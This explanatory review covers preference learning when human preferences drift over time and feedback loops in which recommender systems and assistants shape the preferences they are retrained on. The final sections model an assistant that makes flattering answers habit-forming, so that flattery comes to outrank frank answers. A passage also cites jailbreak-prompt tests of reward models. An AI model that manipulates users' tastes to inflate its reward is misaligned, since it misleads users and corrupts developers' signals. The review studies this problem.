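The fitted reward is now 0.08 higher for the brief answer than for the detailed one, even though the detailed answer still wins most direct comparisons between the two. The reversal happens to match what people currently want, but a different third answer could just as easily have moved the estimate the other way.

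Several papers have found the same sensitivity when the hidden context is who is answering. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two other answers, and the general problem persists with unlimited data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-duplicates of an existing answer can change which answer comes out on top. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by writing DPO's loss as

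loss(θ) = − Σ_ij μ_i μ_j P_ij log sigmoid(θ_i − θ_j)

where P_ij is the probability that people choose answer i over answer j, μ_i is how often answer i enters the comparisons, and θ_i is its fitted score. The mathematics carries over to dates. It matters for ordinary RLHF because each round brings in answers from new models, so μ changes at the same time as preferences might. The newest kinds of answer also have only recent labels while older kinds have a mixture, so different pairs in one dataset can have different values of w.

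Preference learning doesn't reliably recover even the average of people's past rewards, which a developer might settle for. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking matches the average-reward ranking if the context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's reward, under mild conditions on the noise. That condition fails if people tire of long answers, because the change affects some answers more than others. They also proved that no method can always recover the average-reward ranking from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

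The paper's main example is an assistant for college applicants that asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and slightly prefer other content, while a poorer minority badly needs the information. Including it would give a higher average reward, but the trained assistant leaves it out because comparisons record which answer people preferred but not how much it mattered to them. The same could happen when preferences change over time. If every student needed the information in the month before the aid deadline and found it mildly tedious for the rest of the year, an assistant trained on comparisons from the whole year would learn to leave it out.

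### A mixture of real labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people labelled about half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around safety training.

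| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. The criteria came from the same period, but a developer who changed its instructions from "choose the more helpful answer" to "choose the safer answer" halfway through a project would get much the same dataset.

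Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance, which can be used to calculate the share of variation in reward that the answers explain. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden criterion even though the data did not record it. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing agreement about helpfulness.

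A wide range of estimated rewards could be a sign that a dataset combines labels from different periods, but it could equally come from disagreement between people or changes in their mood. It also doesn't show which rewards are current. A cautious policy would avoid answers that people disliked in any period, including answers they now like.

Response times could supply some of the information about preference strength that choices leave out. A 60–40 split might mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. People with strong preferences reach the threshold sooner, so they would decide faster in the second case. The method assumes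 that all labellers have the same threshold. If labellers became more hurried over a year, their thresholds would fall, and their faster choices would look like stronger preferences.

### Giving recent labels more weight

If the labels have dates, a developer can use a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which each reward depends on the date, to estimate what people want now instead of a mixture of past and present preferences. Fitting each date separately would leave too few labels per date, so *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, which deals with sports teams, also uses results from nearby dates. To rank teams at date t, it weights each match by how close it was to t and then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If no Bradley-Terry model is right, the estimate for each date converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model for that date, as in White's result, provided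 that the schedule becomes balanced enough.

Estimating changing strengths takes more data than estimating fixed ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the static model shrinks with the square root of the number of matches per team, so halving it takes four times as many matches. With smoothly changing strengths and a balanced schedule, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* uses similar weighting with a different ranking method and also derives the distribution of its errors, a result not available for the maximum-likelihood version.

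An analyst looking back at a season can use matches from before and after each date. An AI developer wants to know what people prefer today and has only earlier labels. Son and colleagues therefore adapted DPO so that a label's weight falls exponentially with its age. They call the method non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO:

loss(π) = − Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) log sigmoid(h_i)

T is the present time, t_i is the date of label i, and h_i is the same difference in implicit reward as in ordinary DPO. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1.

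The running example shows what γ does. Suppose labelling takes 100 steps, with the same number of labels at each, and the share choosing detail drops from 80% to 30% after step 60. The last column gives the number of steps of equally weighted labels that would produce an estimate of about the same precision.

| γ | Weight on the first period | Estimated difference | Equivalent steps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
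| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 48% | 0.16 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 12% | −0.57 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 1% | −0.81 | 19 |

Setting γ to 0.99 discards little information, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. A γ of 0.9 brings the estimate close to the true −0.85 but loses about as much information as throwing away four fifths of the data. The right γ depends on how much preferences have changed, which the developer usually doesn't know.

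Son and colleagues' guarantee handles this by assuming a limit on the total change, called a variation budget:

Σ_t ‖θ*_(t+1) − θ*_t‖ ≤ B

Here θ*_t holds the parameters of the best policy at date t, and ‖·‖ is the size of the change from one date to the next. The budget doesn't restrict the timing, so preferences can change all at once or a little at a time. The method sets γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where d is the number of parameters, so a larger budget means faster discounting. With high probability, the expected current reward then falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order

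d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels and logarithmic factors are left out. Methods that assume fixed rewards achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. Not all of this difference is necessarily the cost of drift, since Son and colleagues cite an analysis of DPO with fixed preferences and noisy labels that also gives n^(−1/4).

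The guarantee covers simple policies whose scores are weighted sums of known features, not whole language models. It also requires labels from every time step and a known budget B. Since the number of labels n grows in proportion to T, the bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as the developer collects more data. NS-DPO might still work well then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

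### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 labels at each of 100 steps. The true parameters were fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of preferences correctly at step 101 for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worse. Using only the last 33 steps worked about as well after more training, but was more sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

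They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with artificial changes in preference:

| Source of the labels | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, on general prompts | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO up to about 20 points more accurate when the change was late and most labels flipped |
| Scores for helpfulness and then safety | Sudden or gradual | Similar gaps for late sudden changes, and over 10 points for a gradual one |
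| Survey answers from the US and then Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual | NS-DPO above 60%, ordinary methods around 55% |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the policy's implicit reward favoured the currently preferred answer. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO does worst after late changes because most of its training labels reflect the old preferences, as in the example of detailed and brief answers. If every label flips at step 81, 80% of the training labels are the opposite of the current preference, so DPO learns the old preferences well and fails a test based on the new ones.

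Another method puts the date in the prompt so that the model can learn how preferences depend on it. On the survey data, this did little better than ordinary DPO. The test date never appeared in training, so the model would have had to infer that the newest labels were the best guide to preferences on that date.

These experiments show that discounting works when preferences reverse on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens. The researchers created the drift by switching from one scoring model to another or by blending the opinions of two countries, so none of it came from people changing their minds. For the survey data, they kept only answers on which the countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. On the general prompts, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally when no more than 70% of labels flipped. Evidence from real people suggests smaller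 changes. For instance, among Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat for most of 2024.

For the helpfulness and safety data, the researchers also set the discount using the date of the change:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − change point)

For a change at step 81, this gives a γ of about 0.76. Every label from before the change then has less than 1% of the newest label's weight, so the method effectively ignores the older labels because γ was set using the known date of the change. A developer would have to estimate that date first, for example with a change-point test. The other two language-model experiments used a γ of 0.95 throughout, and the results on the artificial problem suggest that a rough choice can be good enough.

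Exponential weighting also assumes that old preferences don't return. In the Pell Grant example, the labels from before last year's deadline are the best guide to what students want before this year's, but NS-DPO would have discounted them most heavily.

### Keeping up with changes

Other methods keep learning as preferences change. Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, focus on DPO's reference model, which can hold the policy back if it stays fixed while the policy improves. Their method replaces the reference between phases of training, but only if the new one scores better and hasn't moved too far. They analyse an idealised version in which Bradley-Terry rewards drift within a known budget V. Over T rounds, the total shortfall is at most of order

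T^κ V + T^(1 − κ/2) √log T + T^(1 − κ) + V

where κ is an exponent that trades one source of error against another. With a fixed budget, the best choice is κ = 2/3, and the average shortfall per round then shrinks roughly with the cube root of T. As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem leaves out several parts of the system they actually built. Their training labels came from running computer programs and scoring the results, so the experiments don't involve changing human preferences.

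The theory of duelling bandits covers a learner that also chooses what to compare. In each round it picks two options and sees only which one wins. Researchers used to judge such a learner against the best single option, but *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why this standard fails when preferences change. Suppose one option is better for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half. A learner that always picks the first option does as well as any fixed choice, yet it picks the worse option in half the rounds. A better standard is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best option in each round.

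*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives an algorithm for choosing among K options over T rounds. Its total dynamic regret is of order √(SKT) if preferences switch S times, or V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) if they vary by a total of V, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants as well, four options and four switches over 10,000 rounds would give a total regret of 400, or 0.04 per round. A duelling bandit can achieve this because it can repeat an old comparison to see whether the answer has changed, whereas NS-DPO can only reweight the labels it already has.

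Retraining a reward model whenever preferences change is expensive. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes having a model infer the present reward from a few current comparisons. The paper proves that adding response times makes the reward identifiable and lets the model adapt to preferences absent from its training data. In experiments on simulated and real human decisions, this made predictions more robust to changes in preference. The method also requires no choice of discount, but it still needs recent comparisons.

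Some methods for repeated training are designed to preserve older preferences. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes CPPO and COPR, which weight new preference data against what the model learned before so that it doesn't forget earlier lessons, whereas NS-DPO is meant to make it forget them. Which approach is right depends on whether the old labels are out of date or just about a different subject. A developer might want to discount last year's labels about length but keep last year's labels about dangerous requests, and a single γ discounts both equally.

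NS-DPO also assumes that something other than the assistant causes preferences to drift. Its drift budget B is the same whichever policy the developer deploys. If the assistant itself changes what people want, the amount of drift depends on the policy the method chooses, and the newest labels, which get the most weight, may be the ones the assistant has influenced most.

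## What happened when recommender systems were trained on choices they had shaped?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products people see, had this problem years before AI assistants did. In simulations, a recommender that learns from clicks it has influenced narrows the range of what people consume. If the simulated people's tastes respond to what they see, the recommender can also push those tastes to extremes. Experiments with real people have found weaker and less consistent effects.

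### How the loop works

1. The system predicts how much a person will like each item and ranks the items accordingly.
2. The person looks mainly at the top of the list and clicks on something there.
3. The system stores the click as evidence of what the person likes.
4. Developers retrain the system on the stored clicks, and it produces the next ranking.

This loop can distort the data even if nobody's tastes change, because people can't click on what they never see. This distortion is called exposure bias. Suppose that anyone who sees either of two videos has a 50% chance of clicking on it. If a site shows the first video to 900 visitors and the second to 100, it will record about 450 clicks on the first and 50 on the second. A system that ranks videos by clicks will treat the first as nine times as popular and show it even more often.

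Seeing many videos of one kind may also change how much people like them. If someone's chance of clicking on the first video rose from 50% to 60% after a month of similar videos, that would be induced preference change. But a rising click rate doesn't prove this, since the system may have become better at finding people who already liked such videos.

### More similar behaviour from fixed tastes

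In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated exposure bias by simulating 100 users who each placed a fixed value on every item. Users knew most of that value before choosing, but they favoured items near the top of the list. They would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed about 6.3 times as valuable.

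The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many of their chosen items overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew every user's true tastes. When they trained a recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained it after every round, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept growing, without a matching gain in the value users received. This happened with every type of recommender they tested except one that ranked items at random. Users who got less value from the system also tended to overlap more with their most similar user.

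Anyone who inferred these users' tastes from their clicks would wrongly conclude that the users had come to like the same things. A later simulation study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), found that the variety of items each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested. The recommender's adoption rate mainly affected the initial level of variety, not the later decline.

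### When tastes follow recommendations

In the model of Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, seeing an item changes a person's interest in it. Write μ_t(a) for the person's interest in item a at time t. If the system shows the item, the chance of a click is sigmoid(μ_t(a)), and in their simulations interest then changes as follows:

μ_(t+1)(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) after a click, or μ_t(a) − δ(a) without one

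The step δ(a) depends on the item. If it is 0.01 and interest is 2, the person clicks 88% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.0076 per showing on average. At an interest of −2, it falls by the same amount. Interest near zero can rise or fall, but once it has moved clearly in one direction, it tends to continue that way.

Jiang and colleagues call a person's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They define two versions, using the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ between current and initial interests:

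- Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again afterwards.
- Under strong degeneracy, the distance grows without limit and doesn't come back.

They then proved conditions under which interest degenerates when a person keeps seeing the same item. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above some threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below that threshold. Even an interest that usually returns to normal can meet this requirement, because a long enough run of chance changes in one direction will eventually carry it past any level. Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on how much interest can change in one step and a consistent drift towards the extremes, meaning that the average change is above some fixed positive amount when interest is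 high enough and below some fixed negative amount when it is low enough. In the simulation, a person with strongly degenerate interest in an item ends up almost certain to click on it or almost certain not to.

The researchers simulated a person choosing from 100 items, five at a time, over 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders. One picked items at random. Two were "oracles" with information no real system has, one knowing the person's current interests and the other knowing every δ(a). The remaining two were bandit algorithms, which balance showing items that have done well against trying others. UCB tries every new item before returning to old ones, while Thompson sampling explores new items less.

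All five systems caused degeneration. The oracles caused it fastest, followed by Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice, so more accurate knowledge of the person made the problem worse. More exploration didn't always slow degeneration. A little random noise in the first oracle's rankings sped it up, because the noise uncovered items in which interest could grow faster, but adding more noise beyond that point slowed it down.

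Adding new items helped more. In a fixed pool, the system has to show at least one item again and again, while a growing pool lets it limit how often anyone sees each one. The researchers tested this over 10,000 steps:

| Recommender | Pool grows with the square root of time | Pool grows at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Degeneration stops | Degeneration stops |
| UCB | Almost stops | Stops |
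| Thompson sampling | Continues | Stops |
| Both oracles | Continues | Continues |

Jiang and colleagues assumed that interest in one item reveals nothing about interest in another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studied a more realistic recommender that generalises between similar items. The recommender represents each person by a list of numbers u and each item by a list x, and predicts that the person will like the item with probability sigmoid(u · x).

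In their model, the person's true reaction is always somewhat stronger than the prediction. With a typical setting, if the system predicts a 62% chance that someone will like an item, the true chance is 79%. The system raises its estimate to match, and the true chance then rises above the new estimate. The researchers proved that this process has only one resting point, where u is zero and the system predicts no preference either way. From any other starting point, u grows at every step. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, people's chances of liking items moved towards 0 or 1.

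The amplification follows from the assumption that people always stay ahead of the system's predictions, and the proof isn't evidence that real people do.

### Convergence and boredom

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, modelled tastes that change direction without becoming stronger. A person's taste p and an item q are both arrows of length 1, and p · q measures how much the person likes the item, from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, taste moves towards an item the person likes or away from one they dislike:

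new p ∝ p + η (p · q) q

The ∝ sign means the model rescales the result to length 1, and η controls how quickly taste changes. Suppose someone mildly likes an item (p · q = 0.5) and η is 0.1. After 20 showings, p · q is about 0.97.

A recommender can therefore do well in this model while learning almost nothing about the person, because it only has to find something they slightly like and keep showing it. If every user gets the nearest available item, groups of people who started with different tastes end up with the same taste.

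Dean and Morgenstern also looked for recommendations that would leave tastes where they began. Always showing the closest item fails unless it matches the person's taste exactly, because taste keeps moving towards it. A random mixture of items can work. For example, if someone's taste lies midway between two fairly similar items, showing each half the time makes their pulls roughly cancel. This approach requires a varied enough set of items and knowledge of the person's original taste. For tastes to settle completely, people must also become less impressionable over time.

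Boredom works in the opposite direction. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too alike. A simpler version of Jiang and colleagues' model covers both cases:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) μ_t + b

If k is positive, interest usually grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k however often the person sees the item. With k = −0.2 and b = 0.2, an interest of 3 falls to 2.6, then 2.28, and approaches 1. A recommender trained on the first few clicks would overestimate how much the person will enjoy the hundredth showing. One trained on later clicks might underestimate how much they would enjoy the item after a break, though this model of interest doesn't include recovery.

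A runaway feedback loop can develop even when people get bored with some items. Jiang and colleagues drew δ(a), the effect of a click on a person's interest in item a, at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click reduced interest in about half of their simulated items. The recommenders designed to maximise clicks still narrowed their choices to the five items for which a click increased interest most.

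### Showing some items at random

A recommender can counter exposure bias by sometimes choosing items at random, so that users are shown even some items it has ranked low. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an intervention forced a recommender to take in new, informative data. With this data, the system could correct mistaken estimates of what users liked, and it matched content to users better in the long run.

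But random recommendations measure people's current tastes, so they can't show what people would have liked without the system's earlier influence. They can also change those tastes, as the random recommender did in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, and they show people items they may not want.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

If the system records how likely it was to show each item to each person, developers can correct for exposure bias afterwards. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed a method from medical statistics, where doctors may give a drug mainly to the patients they expect to benefit. For the share of people who would click on one item, the estimate is

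share = (1/N) Σ_i y_i / P_i

N is the number of people, including those who never saw the item. The sum runs over those who saw it, y_i is 1 if person i clicked and 0 otherwise, and P_i is the chance that the system would show that person the item. This is called inverse-propensity weighting.

Suppose that a site has 500 keen cooks, 80% of whom would click on a cooking video, and 500 other users, 20% of whom would. The true share is 50%. The system shows the video to 90% of the cooks and 10% of the others:

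| Group | People who see the video | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 450 | 360 | 360 / 0.9 = 400 |
| Others | 50 | 10 | 10 / 0.1 = 100 |

Without weighting, 370 clicks from 500 viewers give an estimate that 74% of people would click. With weighting, the estimate is (400 + 100) / 1,000, or 50%, which is correct.

Weighting the clicks makes the estimate noisier. Each click from the second group counts as ten, so three extra clicks by chance would raise the estimate by three percentage points. The method also fails completely for anyone who had no chance of seeing the video, because there are no clicks from them to weight.

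Schnabel and colleagues tested the approach on ratings of songs and coats. They trained models on ratings of items people had mostly chosen for themselves and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats, on a five-point scale. The researchers had to estimate the chances of exposure because users had helped choose what to rate. They showed that imperfect estimates can still give better results than treating every rating as equally likely to appear. However, to make the estimates for songs, they needed a small sample of ratings of randomly chosen songs.

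Weighting doesn't undo changes in taste. If the cooks became keen only because the system had shown them cooking videos for a year, 50% is still the right estimate of how many people would click today, but not of how many would have clicked without those videos. Chaney and colleagues found in preliminary tests that weighting could reduce excess similarity and increase value to users, but their simulated users had fixed tastes.

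### Estimating how a recommender changes people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it was deployed. They trained a network on records of what people saw and what they chose. The network estimates each person's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose converts these into a predicted choice. Developers can then simulate a new recommender by feeding its suggestions and the predicted choices back into the network, one step at a time.

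The researchers scored each recommender by how much people would value the items they chose under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. They call the third set "natural" preferences. These are the total scores for simulated people:

| Recommender's goal | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
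|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A developer who looked only at current preferences would choose the second recommender, although its choices had almost no value by people's initial standards.

The researchers produced this table using the simulation's true rules for how preferences change. When they trained the penalised recommender on their network's predictions instead, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The network was less reliable for evaluation. It estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total at 8.91, when the true total was 6.33, though it still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

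The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated. The method also depends on an assumed rule for how users choose and on past data from varied recommenders. Even a perfect forecast of preference changes wouldn't be enough to determine which ones are bad. The penalty would discourage a recommender from helping someone discover jazz if random recommendations wouldn't have led them to it.

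### What experiments with real people found

In a review of earlier work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recommenders reduce the variety of what people consume. Experiments observe real behaviour but are often short. Simulations can run as long as researchers like, but their results depend on assumptions about how people behave.

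Research on YouTube shows why users' own choices matter. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West describe conflicting evidence. Automated programs that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as links from other websites. A later study co-written by Ribeiro, reported in Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024), suggests that someone following YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

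These studies measure what people watch, which can change while their opinions stay the same. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured opinions as well. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube, and varied how partisan the recommendations were. The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term.

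This is good evidence against large, immediate effects on political attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about slow changes, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Political attitudes may also be harder to shift than tastes in music or writing style.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a longer experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified people for whom more than a quarter of the videos recommended over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these people, they cut the recommender's scores for such videos to a tenth, and they used another 37,000 as a control group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests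 that the system had been showing them more of it than was good for engagement. The drop in what they saw doesn't show that their tastes changed, because the intervention directly caused it.

Platforms can also keep some users on an old recommender while everyone else gets improvements. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses such a "holdback" test at Netflix, in which a control group didn't receive the changes made in 2025. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of those improvements on what people watch. But both groups used recommenders trained on earlier viewing, so the comparison can't show what people would watch if no recommender had ever influenced them.

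### What carries over to assistants

Inverse-propensity weighting is hard to apply to an assistant's answers. A recommender chooses from a list of existing items and can record its chance of showing each one, but an assistant writes a new answer every time. Developers can calculate the chance of the assistant writing that exact answer, but it is usually tiny. If an answer has 200 tokens and the assistant had an 80% chance of choosing each one, the chance of the whole answer is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. Dividing each answer's weight by such a small number would let a few unlikely answers outweigh all the other data. A developer could instead record the chance of a broad type of answer, such as a long or short one, but would have to decide in advance which types matter.

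Paired comparisons avoid part of the problem because people see both answers, whereas someone who doesn't click on a video may never have noticed it. But the assistant still influences which answers people compare. If it always writes at length, they will compare long answers with long answers, and their choices will be weak evidence of whether they would prefer a short one. Thumbs-up ratings are more like clicks, because the user sees and rates only one answer.

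An assistant's constant supply of new text doesn't necessarily offer the same protection as a growing pool of items. Jiang and colleagues' "items" can also be categories, and an assistant can repeat one style in thousands of different answers. If people's tastes respond to length or flattery, changing the words won't stop the feedback loop.

The feedback loop may be weaker when developers rely on paid annotators. A recommender learns from the same people whose tastes it may have changed, while an annotator may never use the assistant outside work. Annotators still read the assistant's answers all day, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that working with better models had raised their crowdworkers' expectations.

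## What happens when an assistant is trained on preferences it helped to form?

If an assistant changes what people like, and its developer retrains it on their new choices, the learned reward can match those choices exactly and still differ from what people would have wanted without the assistant. It can even rank answers in a different order. Mathematical models show how this could happen. Experiments with people support some of the steps, but no study has observed the whole process.

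### Models that change their own data

Most machine learning assumes that the data would be the same whichever model the developer released. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use, and describe retraining as

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

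A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces would leave it unchanged.

A stable model isn't always the most accurate one available. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin has a 70% chance of heads when the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the chance of heads by 5 points, to 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, since it raises the chance to only about 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for gains of this kind, since it takes each batch of data as given.

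Retraining provably converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough, and if similar models produce similar data. The condition is εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes, and β and γ describe the loss's smoothness and curvature.

The basic theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first one released (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). This doesn't describe tastes that build up over months of use, though later extensions account for responses to the whole history of models.

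### The retraining equation

People respond to a model's answers, and two networks with different parameters can give the same answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions rather than on its parameters. Hardt does the same in a simple model of retraining.

Suppose that people give each answer a numerical rating. Write f*(x) for the part of their taste for answer x that doesn't depend on the deployed model, and f_t(x) for the reward that the model from round t assigns to x. The key assumption is that

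average rating of x = a f*(x) + b f_t(x)

The number a is the strength of people's independent taste, and b is the strength of the model's influence. People come to like what the model rewards if b is positive, perhaps because they see more of it, and tire of it if b is negative.

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average rating, so the next model learns

f_(t+1)(x) = a f*(x) + b f_t(x)

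At a stable point, f_(t+1) and f_t are the same function f. Then f = a f* + b f, which gives

f = a f* / (1 − b)

Subtracting this from the retraining equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by b. The learned reward therefore settles if b is between −1 and 1.

Take an answer with an independent value of 1, and let a = 1. If the developer collected the first ratings before releasing any assistant, the first learned reward is also 1. Later rounds depend on b:

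| b | Learned reward in the first four rounds | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Settles at 10 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Never settles |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows without limit |

With b = 0.5, the final reward is twice the independent taste. It also fits the data perfectly, because people now give the answer an average rating of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Collecting more ratings or testing the model on fresh ones would reveal no error.

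Strong influence also slows convergence. With b = 0.9, retraining takes 22 rounds to close 90% of the gap. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. An assistant with strong influence could take years to reach its stable point, and people's independent tastes could change for other reasons in the meantime.

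Hardt draws a fairly optimistic conclusion from the equation. If a and b are the same for every answer, the stable reward is a multiple of f*, so it ranks the answers correctly. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually rank items by quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the reward settles at f* itself, because the model's influence replaces part of people's taste. In the table, the influence adds to their taste, so the same b makes the reward ten times too large.

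### When influence is unequal

The ranking can go wrong if the assistant influences some tastes more than others. The stable reward for each answer is then

f(x) = a(x) f*(x) / (1 − b(x))

Suppose that people independently value a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.8, and that a is 1 for both. Suppose flattery is more habit-forming, so b is 0.2 for the frank answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. The stable rewards are then 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 for the frank answer and 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0 for the flattering one, so the flattering answer ends up with the higher reward.

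A reward model trained on ratings from before the assistant's release gives the flattering answer 0.8 and the other answer 1.0. After just one retraining on ratings the assistant has influenced, the order reverses, with rewards of 1.28 for the flattering answer and 1.2 for the other. The developer would also find that users agreed with the new ranking, because by then they would rate the flattering answer higher.

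### What regularisation does when influence is strong

Developers often add a penalty for large values when fitting a model, usually to stop it from fitting noise. Hardt shows that such a penalty can also control feedback. If the developer adds δ f(x)² to the squared error, the retraining equation becomes

f_(t+1) = (a f* + b f_t) / (1 + δ)

The reward now settles if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the stable point is a f* / (1 + δ − b). With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the unpenalised reward in the table grows without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 makes it settle at 2, and δ = 3 makes it settle at 0.4. The stable reward therefore depends on the developer's choice of δ as well as on people's tastes. The ranking is still correct if influence is equal.

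A large enough penalty can also correct the ranking when influence is unequal. In the example of frank and flattering answers, the frank answer ranks first again for any δ above 1.2. With δ = 2, the rewards are about 0.36 for the frank answer and 0.33 for the flattering one.

The penalty works because a smaller deployed reward has less influence on people. In RLHF, though, the policy depends on the reward divided by β, the coefficient that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A developer who shrank the rewards and then lowered β to get a livelier assistant would undo the protection.

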